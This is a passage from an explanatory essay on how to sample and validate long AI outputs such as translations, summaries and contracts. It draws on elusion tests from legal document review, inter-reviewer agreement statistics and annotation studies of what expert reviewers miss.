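| 200 | 3,400 | 7% ± 4 points |
| 625 | 10,600 | 7% ± 2 points |
| 2,500 | 42,500 | 7% ± 1 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as much reading, and the margin does not change abruptly at 200 sentences. That number came from a separate simulation of post-editing distance, which measures how much an editor changes a machine translation. The researchers judged the margin too wide below 200 sentences. Logrus Global, the lead author's company, has since cited the same paper as showing a minimum of 100. The translation platform Smartling warns its users that a review of fewer than 1,000 words is inconclusive. These cut-offs are judgments about how much uncertainty is tolerable.

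Most clients need only a pass or fail, for which a rough estimate might be enough. Suppose a client allows 5 minor errors per 1,000 words, a good text has 2.5, and a bad one has 10. If errors are independent and the reviewer catches them all, the risks of failing the good text and passing the bad one are as follows.

| Sample | Errors allowed | Good text fails | Bad text passes |
|---|---|---|---|
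| 300 words | 1 | 17% | 20% |
| 1,000 words | 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 3,400 words | 17 | under 1% | under 1% |

At 300 words, about one verdict in five or six is wrong even though the two texts differ by a factor of four. The Council's statement therefore doesn't fit its earlier finding if the 300 words are a sample from a longer text. It makes sense if they are the whole text, because then there is no sampling error. A sample of about 1,000 words is a reasonable minimum for telling clearly good texts from clearly bad ones, and a client who needs to separate texts closer in quality has to read several times as much.

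Weighting errors by severity means the evaluator has to read a larger sample. If 90 errors in 100 are minor, 9 are major and 1 is critical, then under MQM's penalties of 1, 5 and 25 the score depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a critical error. The evaluator would need about 3.7 times as much text to estimate the penalty total with the same relative precision as the number of errors.

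Small samples also need a better formula. If a reviewer finds one error on a page of 15 sentences, the simple formula gives a range from zero to just under 20% of sentences. Zero is impossible, because the reviewer has found an error. The Wilson interval, which Gladkoff and colleagues recommend in the later paper for small samples, gives 1% to 30%.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have more experience than translators with checking software output by sampling it. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands or millions of documents and hand over every one relevant to the dispute. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people read from the top of the list until they find few relevant ones, then stop. The lawyers then have to show that the unread documents don't include too many relevant ones.

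An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents that reviewers left unread. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example. Reviewers have found 30,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They draw 383 of the unread documents at random and find 5 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 5 ÷ 383, or 1.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 3%. That interval corresponds to roughly 400 to 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 unread.

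Whether this is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the reviewers had already found. Here they had found 30,000, so the detection rate, which lawyers call recall, is between 30,000 ÷ 33,000 and 30,000 ÷ 30,400, or about 91% to 99%. If they had found only 4,000, the same sample result of 5 in 383 would put the rate between 57% and 91%.

The sample size should therefore depend on what the lawyers need to prove. ACEDS shows how to calculate it from the required detection rate. To prove a rate of at least 75% after finding 4,000 relevant documents, the lawyers can have missed no more than 1,333, or 1.33% of the unread pile. A sample of 1,078 documents from that pile is enough to establish this if no more than 7 are relevant.

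The same test works when an automatic checker screens a long text and people read only what it flags. In the first section's example, a translation of 5,000 sentences, the checker caught 80 of 100 errors and left 4,675 sentences unflagged. If a reviewer reads 300 of the unflagged sentences and finds no errors, then by the rule of three there could still be about 47 errors among the 4,675. The checker's detection rate could therefore be as low as 80 ÷ 127, or 63%. With the 20 errors the checker actually missed, a reviewer would find none in about a quarter of such samples.

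### What elusion tests miss

An elusion test covers only the documents that nobody read. It cannot reveal relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents:

| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
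| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The lawyers would calculate 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%, if they used the unread pile alone. The full calculation gives 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%, because the reviewers had rejected more relevant documents than they kept. Sampling each pile separately and combining the results is called stratified validation.

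O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two approaches in a real Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company. Ten experienced barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten topics, using two programs. For one program, the barristers then ran elusion tests on their own work, and an independent reviewer checked the same samples. For six topics, an independent reviewer also judged a stratified sample without knowing any earlier classifications. The table shows the resulting estimates of that program's detection rate.

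| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reviewer | Stratified blind sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

On five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion tests gave estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the stratified samples did. On topic 4, the elusion test's estimate was 14 points lower, so the test doesn't always overstate how well the review did. The test can be very unreliable when relevant documents are rare. On topic 9, for example, a second opinion on the same sample changed the estimate from 91% to 40%.

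O'Halloran and colleagues blame the high figures partly on bias. Reviewers in an elusion test know that the sample comes from the rejected documents, expect to find nothing, and are often judging their own work. Grossman and Cormack cite several experiments as evidence that such knowledge sways reviewers whatever their motivation. The Irish results support this explanation only weakly. If bias had been the main cause, the independent reviewer should have found more missed documents, which would have lowered the estimates. Instead, the estimates rose on three topics and fell on two. Most of the gap is more likely due to mistakes among the documents that people had already read.

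Two of the five researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had also developed the competing program. This gives more reason to question the finding that their program did better than to question the arithmetic of the two tests, and other evidence supports what the tests showed. An ACEDS article reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a detection rate of 100%. An expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection put the rate at 64%, because contract reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents. Courts in two large American cases, over Uber and insulin prices, have refused to let companies rely on elusion samples alone. The article was written by an adviser to plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks.

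A sample of unflagged sentences tests the checker but not the people working with it, who may leave errors in by dismissing a correct flag or replacing one mistranslation with another. A sound validation sample would therefore mix unflagged sentences, sentences whose flags were dismissed and corrected sentences, in random order, and have them judged by someone who hasn't seen the earlier decisions. The organizer can also plant a few known errors to give the reviewer a reason to stay alert and to measure how many are caught.

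For the legal version, Grossman and Cormack suggest sampling 400 documents marked relevant, 400 that people rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The last sample is the largest because relevant documents should be rarest among those the software excluded.

### Designs for long AI outputs

For a translation, the simplest sound design is a random sample of segments from the whole text. A computer should pick from the numbered segments, because people who choose for themselves tend to read the opening and whatever looks interesting. EDRM warns of coverage bias, which arises when the method leaves out part of the material. In a long translation, tables, footnotes and appendices are the most easily left out, and they may well contain the most important numbers.

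**Stratifying by risk.** A reviewer who knows where errors would do most harm can read more of the segments where they could occur. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 segments contain doses, amounts or negations, and the reviewer reads 200 of those and 100 of the other 5,400. A fatal error in the risky group has a one-in-three chance of falling in the sample, compared with one in twenty if the 300 segments were drawn at random from all 6,000.

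The results from each group need to be weighted by the group's size. If 4 of the 200 risky segments and 1 of the 100 ordinary ones contain errors, the estimates are 12 errors in the risky group and 54 in the rest, or 66 in total. Pooling the 5 errors in 300 segments would give an estimate of 100, because risky segments make up a much larger share of the sample than of the whole output. For a contract, it often makes sense to read every clause on liability, payment and termination and to sample only the standard wording.

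Stratifying works less well when reviewers choose where to read based on a poor prediction. Saldías and colleagues also tried concentrating on documents where automatic scores suggested that quality varied most. This did worse than picking segments at random, raising the average error from 0.171 to 0.213 points for English to German and from 0.290 to 0.356 for Chinese to English. The automatic scores agreed only loosely with human ones, and the method assigned too few segments to documents that looked uniform but weren't. A reviewer who uses an automatic checker's scores to choose passages should therefore still read a fair number that the checker rates as safe. The reviewer can also use the same sample to correct the checker's error count.

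Grossman and Cormack recommend targeted searches in addition to random sampling when the concern is a rare but important error. In a translated manual, a reviewer could check every number and every "not". The reviewer can't estimate the overall error rate from these searches, but they are much better than random sampling for finding an error such as a lethal dose.

**Reading whole passages.** Some errors can't be seen in a single segment, such as a translation switching between two terms for the same part, or "she" referring to the wrong sister. Reviewers can catch these by reading whole passages, but this increases the design effect. For the same number of segments, many short passages increase it less than a few long ones. With ρ at 0.1, 300 segments in passages of 20 give as much precision as 103 scattered segments, while 300 in passages of 5 give as much as 214.

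Short passages have a cost of their own, since the reviewer has to find each place in both texts and pick up the context. If that takes as long as checking k segments, the most efficient passage length is

m = √(k × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

With k = 5 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 7 segments. Reading passages of that length won't reveal contradictions between distant clauses of a contract, so someone has to trace defined terms and cross-references through the whole draft.

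Checking only some of a book summary's units, as LongEval does, saves little time for a reviewer who doesn't know the book.

To estimate omissions, the reviewer has to sample the source instead of the output. For a translation, the mathematics is the same as before. If 300 random source segments all have a counterpart in the translation, at most about 1% of the source segments are missing. The reviewer should sample passages here as well, because a model that skips text may skip a whole page at once.

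A sample of source passages is much less informative for a summary, because a good summary leaves most passages out. Suppose a 300-page book contains 20 events that any good summary must mention, each on a different page. A random sample of 30 pages will include about 2 of them. If the summary mentions both, the checker can conclude with 95% confidence only that it omits no more than 15 of the 20.

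Sampling whole chapters works better. A reader reads ten chapters, writes down the two most important points of each, and only then opens the summary. As with blind review in a lawsuit, the order matters because a reader who has seen the summary may regard whatever it leaves out as unimportant. If the summary covers all 20 points, then by the rule of three, about 15% of such points could still be missing from it. Even that figure is optimistic because points from the same chapter tend to be present or absent together. A chapter's most important points may also not matter to the book, so a second reader reviews any listed point the summary omits before the omission counts as an error.

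The client's instructions and the agreed terms for a contract often come to a few dozen points, so the reviewer can list them and look for every one in the draft instead of sampling. That list will not include clauses that the law requires but nobody mentioned, so the reviewer also needs a separate checklist for that type of contract.

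## Agreement studies: how consistently expert reviewers find errors

Finding no errors in a sample is strong evidence that the full text is faithful only if the reviewer catches most errors. One way to test this is to give two experts the same pages and compare what they mark. They usually disagree about a large share of the errors. The text probably has more errors than either expert found if one of them overlooked a mistake that both would recognize, but not necessarily if they judged the same wording differently.

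### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of sentences on which two reviewers reach the same verdict. It is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree about almost every sentence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing their agreement with what they would reach by marking the same number of sentences at random:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

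Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The table shows two pairs of reviewers who each check 1,000 sentences.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark an error | 10 | 490 |
| Only A marks one | 10 | 10 |
| Only B marks one | 15 | 15 |
| Neither marks one | 965 | 485 |
| Raw agreement | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Chance agreement | 95.6% | 50% |
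| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Where errors are rare, A marks 20 of 1,000 sentences and B marks 25. If they marked sentences at random, they would both mark a given sentence 0.05% of the time (2% × 2.5%) and both pass it 95.55% of the time (98% × 97.5%), so they would agree on about 95.6% of sentences. Their actual agreement of 97.5% is only slightly higher.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) uses a simpler measure called overlap, which ignores everything neither reviewer marked. A and B marked 35 different sentences between them, and both marked 10 of them, so their overlap is 29%.

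Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can handle more than two reviewers and missing judgments. It can also give less weight to disagreements about whether an error is minor or major than to disagreements about whether there is an error. For A and B, alpha is also 0.43.

Both coefficients depend on the text as well as the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers working independently each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct sentences. Their kappa will be about 0.45 if 30% of sentences contain an error, 0.34 if 5% do, and 0.13 if 1% do. The same reviewers seem less reliable on a better translation, so a low kappa on a good text does not necessarily mean they were careless.

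### Translators often mark different errors

On real translations, agreement is often lower than in the example. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, calculated both coefficients for professional MQM annotations of English-to-German translations from the 2020 and 2021 machine translation competitions. Kappa for segments was 0.21 and 0.23, and alpha for error spans was 0.46 and 0.50. For 40 passages, they also asked six experts whether a professional's translation or one by OpenAI's GPT-4 was better. Pairs of experts agreed 62% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

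Experts are still much better judges than untrained raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Google researchers led by Markus Freitag had professional translators mark errors in entries from the 2020 competition. For Chinese to English, the organizers had used crowd workers, who compared each entry with a reference translation without seeing the original. The crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals, who saw the original and the whole document, ranked the same translation above every machine system. Those systems are long out of date, but the result helped persuade researchers to use expert annotation.

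The professionals differed widely in strictness, though. Six of them annotated the Chinese-to-English entries, and each annotated about the same number of segments from every system. The strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. At that ratio, a 1,000-word text that got 8 points from the lenient reviewer would get about 14 from the strict one. If the client allows 10, the text would pass with the lenient reviewer and fail with the strict one.

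*Error Span Annotation* found an even larger gap between groups. Professionals working with MQM had marked 3.37 errors per segment in English-to-German entries from the 2023 competition. The researchers hired another group of experienced MQM annotators, who marked 0.53 in the same translations. Yet both groups ranked the systems in almost the same order, agreeing on about 95% of all pairs of systems, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average over thousands of segments. That agreement is good enough for choosing a translation system, but correcting a particular contract requires finding the actual errors.

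Reviewers also disagree with themselves. When the MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped even partly with one from the other round, and 17% of all marked errors both overlapped and had the same severity.

The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, such as "squirrels tense" at the end of a sentence about postponing a meeting. MQM annotators marked 76% of these errors. Another group used the study's faster method, in which annotators mark errors without categorizing them and give an overall score. They marked only 56%, but this somewhat understates what they noticed, because they gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. Random words should be easier to spot than a fluent mistranslation, so detection rates for real errors may well be lower.

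### What a second reading adds

If reviewers overlook errors that they would recognize, they should find more on a second reading. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google in *MQM Re-Annotation*, with 18 professional translators who regularly do MQM work. The texts were news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German.

Three translators annotated each document independently. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their own annotations, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised annotations from an automatic checker. The translators could delete, change or add error annotations, and nobody told them who or what had made the original ones. The table gives the results as percentages of the errors already marked, with Chinese to English first, then English to German.

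| Starting point | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own annotations | 81%, 83% | 8%, 6% | 11%, 10% | 30%, 41% |
| Another translator's | 62%, 67% | 13%, 12% | 25%, 21% | 59%, 55% |
| Automatic checker's | 48%, 48% | 23%, 28% | 29%, 25% | 174%, 202% |

A translator who had marked 100 errors typically deleted about 10 on rereading and added 30 to 41. If the revised lists were correct and complete, the translator had caught about 75% of errors on the first reading for Chinese to English and 69% for English to German. When another translator revised the list, the figures were 56% and 59% respectively. The true rates would be lower if both readings missed some errors, but higher if some of the added errors were false alarms.

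Most of the additions were probably real errors, because revised annotations by different translators matched each other better than first attempts did. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about which characters were wrong rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. People who mark more text will overlap more by chance, which could explain part of this. But agreement about which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal, also rose, from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57% to 66% for English to German. Extra marks placed at random would be unlikely to have that effect.

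A reviewer who starts from someone else's list of errors may trust it too much. To measure this, Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors in places where none of the three translators had marked anything. Reviewers left 13% of these random marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, though the researchers had expected almost none. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. The median reviewer kept 9% for Chinese to English and 14% for English to German. Some of the random marks may have landed on real errors that all three translators had missed.

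On a first reading, people marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic checkers, which were built on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Reviewers who started from the checkers' annotations marked so many more that they ended up with roughly as many errors as people who started from nothing. Their annotations also matched the revised human ones better in almost every comparison, and they took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. So even an incomplete list of errors can help, at least for professionals checking short news texts. The study tried only two checkers, both reasonably good for their time, and a worse one might have misled people more than it helped them.

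### Lawyers reviewing the same documents

Lawyers reviewing documents for a lawsuit often disagree, even though they have the simpler task of deciding only whether each document is relevant.

A company looking for a review provider had seven teams of lawyers, five from review providers and two from law firms, code the same 28,209 documents. Each team had about three hours of training on the case, a written protocol and a coding manual. Thomas Barnett and Svetlana Godjevac analyzed the results for the DESI IV *Workshop on Setting Standards for Searching Electronically Stored Information In Discovery Proceedings* (2011). Treating each email and its attachments as one item, they found that all seven teams agreed on 43% of items. Guessing would have produced unanimity on less than 2%, but most of the agreement was about irrelevant items. Of the 7,960 items that at least one team marked relevant,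 all seven marked only 1,063 (13%) relevant.

Seven teams are unlikely to all agree, even when pairs of them often do. Pairs of teams agreed on 66% to 85% of items, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.70. The company had planned to grade the providers against one of the law firms, then tried the other. It decided that neither firm was accurate enough to serve as the standard, and it never found a winner among the providers.

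Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied a document review from Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. For that review, 225 lawyers spent four months on 1.6 million documents, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents.

| | Team B: relevant | Team B: not relevant |
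|---|---|---|
| Team A: relevant | 580 | 629 |
| Team A: not relevant | 858 | 2,933 |

The teams agreed on 70% of documents, but kappa was only 0.24, and Grossman and Cormack calculated an overlap of 28%. Of the 488 documents in the sample that the lawyers in the original review had marked relevant, Team A also marked 49% relevant and Team B 54%.

A senior Verizon lawyer then settled the 1,487 disagreements, siding with Team A in 796 and Team B in 691, so neither team was clearly better. A client with only one of these reviews could not have known how much the other would have differed.

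### Mistake or difference of opinion?

The MQM Council describes low agreement as a problem in very small samples, such as a single sentence. Lommel, Burchardt and Popovic concluded more broadly, in earlier work on MQM, that disagreement is probably endemic to translation evaluation, partly because people differ in how they understand a problem, its cause and how to fix it.

Reviewers can count errors differently even when they agree about what went wrong. *Error Span Annotation* gives the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a machine translated into German with a verb for entering data. The correct verb would also need a different auxiliary, which comes several words earlier in the sentence. One reviewer might record the wrong verb and auxiliary as one error, and another might record them as two.

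Barnett and Godjevac similarly argue that relevance is a matter of degree, so teams forced to answer yes or no draw the line in different places. Their data fit this explanation well, since the seven teams marked between 23% and 54% of items as relevant. Given that gap, all seven could not have agreed on more than 69% of items even if they had ranked every document in the same order. Random lapses of attention would not make one team so much stricter than another over 12,000 items.

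*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) attributes most disagreement among reviewers to human error. It begins with a game in which 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and judged, without a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. The players gave nine different sets of answers, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 96%, even though height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a question has no right answer.

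Grossman and Cormack's main evidence comes from a 2009 competition for legal search tools. Law students and contract lawyers had judged about 49,000 documents, and competing teams could appeal those decisions to senior lawyers, who reversed 2,652 of them. Grossman and Cormack expected most of the reversed decisions to be borderline. After examining samples, they considered the senior lawyers clearly right in nearly 90% of cases, and clearly wrong in about 5%. About 5% were arguable.

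Many of the mistakes were simple. For a request about the destruction of documents, a first reviewer misjudged an email that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively. For a request about football, a first reviewer misjudged an email that was plainly about baseball. By contrast, an email about deleting spare copies of a list was arguable, because doing so might or might not count as destroying documents.

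The 5% figure probably understates ambiguity, because the researchers examined only successful appeals, and the teams had good reason to appeal decisions that looked plainly wrong and leave doubtful ones alone. Both researchers had also been involved in the competition, Grossman as one of the senior lawyers. When she reconsidered ten of her own decisions without seeing her earlier answers, she reversed three and called two arguable. Cormack had chosen those ten because he found them doubtful or wrong, so the result is weak evidence of her overall accuracy, but it does show that an expert can give a definite answer to a borderline question and later give the opposite one.

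For summaries, Ding and colleagues give the two explanations separate labels. "Out-Dependent" marks sentences that need outside knowledge, and "Ambiguous" marks sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. For example, one summary said that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. About 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous, so in this material a clear rule about outside knowledge would settle far more disputes than careful attention to wording.

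Ding and colleagues also found plain mistakes among cases that earlier annotators had considered questionable. In one, a summary said that a golfer had tied a record by hitting two holes-in-one, but the record was five holes-in-one by all players in one day. Their own labels also contained mistakes, and they thank a colleague for correcting dozens of them.

Several kinds of evidence can help tell reviewers' mistakes from differences of opinion. In the Google study, translators who rechecked their own reviews added about three or four error marks for every one they deleted. If their standards had wavered at random, they should have added and deleted about equally, so most of the difference probably came from errors they had missed the first time, though they could also have become stricter.

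The translators' responses to each other's annotations are more informative. They deleted 25% of another translator's errors for Chinese to English and 21% for English to German. They probably disagreed with more than that, because people tend to accept what is already there. Barnett and Godjevac quote a similar warning from research on medical billing codes, that reviewers are more likely to approve a choice than to make the same one independently. The translators deleted 82% and 71% of the planted errors. If they deleted other marks they disagreed with at the same rates, they disagreed with roughly 30% of each other's errors in both language pairs. That leaves about 70% that they agreed with, although only about a third of their marks had matched when they worked separately. Very roughly, then, they agreed on a third of the marks from the start and disputed just under a third. The rest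 were errors that one translator had overlooked but accepted once someone else pointed them out.

Giving reviewers better instructions is another way to test why they disagree, because it should help if they disagree about the rules but not if the text is ambiguous. *Agree to Disagree* (Popović, 2021) found that more precise instructions easily improve agreement about omissions and verb forms. This is encouraging for book summaries, where reviewers often disagree about omissions because they haven't been told what the summary should include.

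Repeated judgments by one person are also useful because they show inconsistency that differences between reviewers cannot explain. For *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman worked with a state archivist who had sorted 401,960 emails from the office of a former governor of Virginia. More than two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions, and changed his mind about 901, or 32%. The sample did not represent the whole collection evenly, so 32% is not his overall rate of inconsistency. He may have made mistakes, changed his standards, or found some emails so borderline that he could have decided either way.

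Even experts often overlook errors. The strongest evidence is that people accept many errors once someone points them out. Reviewers also show large and persistent differences in strictness, especially when they have to answer yes or no about a matter of degree. A client can find out which problem is more serious in a particular text by giving the disputed passages to a third expert, who labels each one "clearly an error", "clearly not an error" or "arguable" without knowing who marked what. If most of the disputed passages in a translated contract are clear errors, another reading is worth paying for, but if most are arguable, clearer instructions will probably help more.

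### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many errors neither of them found. Suppose A finds 20 errors and B finds 25, with 10 in common. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If B's 25 are half of the total, the text contains about 50:

estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) ÷ errors in common

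estimated total = (20 × 25) ÷ 10 = 50

If reviewer A finds 20 errors and reviewer B finds 25, with 10 in common, then A has found 10 of B's 25 errors, a detection rate of about 40%. A's 20 errors are therefore about 40% of the total, which puts the total at about 50. Together the reviewers found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different errors, so about 15 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by tagging and releasing some animals and then counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch.

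The estimate is rough because the reviewers found only 10 errors in common. Its approximate 95% range runs from 35, the number of errors already found, to about 63. This range accounts only for chance, and the estimate can be much too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

The formula assumes that the errors A found are no easier for B to find than the ones A missed. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors. The table shows a text with 100 errors in which the expected counts for A and B are almost the same as before.

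| | Errors in the text | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 16.5 (55%) | 18 (60%) | 9.9 |
| Subtle | 70 | 3.5 (5%) | 7 (10%) | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 25 | about 10 |

The formula still estimates about 50 errors, 15 of them unseen, although 65 are actually unseen. The errors A finds are mostly obvious, so B's success in finding them overstates how well B finds errors in general. This happens even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

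Two reviewers who both check the output sentence by sentence are likely to miss omissions. Two people checking a contract may both be unaware of a clause that the law requires, and two readers of a book summary may have forgotten the same chapter. If both reviewers look only at the passages an automatic checker flags, they will also miss any errors elsewhere.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose 5 of the passages that only A marked and 5 of those that only B marked turn out to be correct. The estimate falls to (15 × 20) ÷ 10 = 30 errors, with 5 unseen instead of 15. Someone therefore has to decide which disputed marks are real errors before using the formula.

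The Verizon documents show how much this matters. Team A marked 1,209 documents relevant and Team B marked 1,438, with 580 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 3,000 relevant documents. But the senior lawyer accepted only about 375 of the 1,487 disputed documents. Counting only the documents that both teams marked or the lawyer accepted, Team A found about 736 and Team B about 798, and the estimated total drops to about 1,010. Together the teams found about 955 of these, which leaves fewer than 60 that both teams missed.

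Even that estimate may be too low. In the same sample, both later teams rejected 139 documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant. The senior lawyer never looked at these because the two teams agreed about them. The original lawyers may have been wrong, but if even half of these documents are relevant, the teams missed more than the formula implies.

A third reviewer allows a better calculation. With two reviewers, each passage falls into one of four groups, and the group sizes provide three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of passages with errors, two detection rates and two false alarm rates. The simple formula reduces these to three by assuming that nobody raises false alarms. With three reviewers, there are eight groups and seven independent numbers, exactly enough to estimate the share of passages with errors and both rates for each reviewer. Cormack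 and Grossman describe this method, called latent class analysis. It still assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are independent among passages with the same true status. If all three reviewers miss the same kind of omission, the calculation will again underestimate the number of errors, and adding more reviewers who miss it too will not correct the estimate.

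## Annotation studies of long texts: what careful readers miss

Reviewers may pass a text that contains errors because they overlooked them, or because the task made the errors hard to report, either because it required one verdict on too much text or because the form had no place for the problem. Since 2023, researchers have found evidence of all three causes in summaries of stories and books and in translated documents.

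### One verdict or many

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 about models that write summaries of 150 words or more. Of these, 101 reported no human evaluation, and another 17 reported it only for short summaries. Of the remaining 44 papers, 37 asked reviewers for a single verdict on each whole summary, and only 12 reported how well the reviewers agreed.

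Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and others of biomedical papers of about 3,100 words. In one method, three reviewers each rated the faithfulness of the whole summary. In the other, three reviewers each marked every clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the score was the percentage of faithful clauses. The table shows how far the reviewers' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

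| Summaries | One verdict on the whole | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. Two reviewers who each reject 2 clauses out of 20 both give the summary a score of 90, even if they reject different clauses. The smaller spread is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the reviewers found the same errors. Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order.

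*Averaging Bias* provides more direct evidence that a single verdict hides errors. Most collections of labeled summaries assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The paper tested whether the people who labeled four such collections had followed this rule. The researchers had five language models score every sentence as 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, then took both the minimum and the mean of each summary's scores. For a summary with scores of 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0, as the rule requires, and the mean is 0.67.

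On two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The largest gap was between correlations of 0.29 and 0.15. The highest correlation in the study was 0.47, so neither rule predicts the human labels very well.

The comparison also puts the minimum at a slight disadvantage, because if a model wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean barely changes. To check for such errors, the researchers labeled 492 sentences by hand and found that the models misjudged 10% to 29% of them, depending on the model and the collection. They calculated that this error rate was low enough for the test to work.

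They also looked for summaries that people had accepted even though all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these from each collection and decided whether the sentences that all five had flagged were unfaithful.

| Collection | Average length | Accepted summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences that the review upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 sentences | 2% | 10 of 13 |
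| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 sentences | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 sentences | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 sentences | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The review upheld 61 of the 78 flags. If its small sample is typical, roughly three in ten of the accepted summaries in AggreFact-Other contain a real error. These texts are very short, and it is unclear how the result extends to long ones. The collection with the longest summaries had a much lower share of suspicious ones than the collection with the shortest, though the collections differ in many other ways.

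The test for "averaging bias" can't distinguish people who notice a bad sentence but let it pass because the rest is good, as the name suggests, from people who don't notice it. Suppose a reviewer rejects a summary whenever they notice a bad sentence, but notices each bad sentence only half the time. That reviewer will accept half of the summaries with one bad sentence, a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three. Acceptance will fall as the proportion of bad sentences rises, as it would if the reviewer were averaging.

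The remedy depends on whether reviewers are too tolerant of errors or overlook them. Reviewers who are too tolerant need a clearer rule, or a form that asks about each sentence. Such a form should also help reviewers who overlook errors, although they may still miss them. Even sentences may be too large a unit. When the researchers repeated the test on human labels for single sentences, using model verdicts on the separate statements inside them, the mean again did better in every comparison.

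Smaller units don't always lead to a different conclusion. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers to compare human and AI translations of the openings of novels. The readers first read both versions of an 8,000-word excerpt in full. At least a day later, they compared the same versions in pieces of about 300 words. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts (63%) and in 522 of 772 comparisons of pieces (68%). The shares are similar, though only the second result was statistically significant. The smaller pieces helped mainly by producing many more verdicts. The study measured which version readers liked better, and a reader can easily like an unfaithful translation.

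### How much of a summary can go unread

Checking every clause takes time, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each reviewer had checked only a random half of the clauses. The scores ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as the full check did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.78 and 0.89. If there are no ties, the half check and the full check agreed on the better summary in roughly 89% to 95% of pairs.

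However, reviewers' scores for the same summary differed by 30% to 40% more. For the biomedical papers, scores based on 30% or fewer of the clauses varied more than single verdicts on whole summaries.

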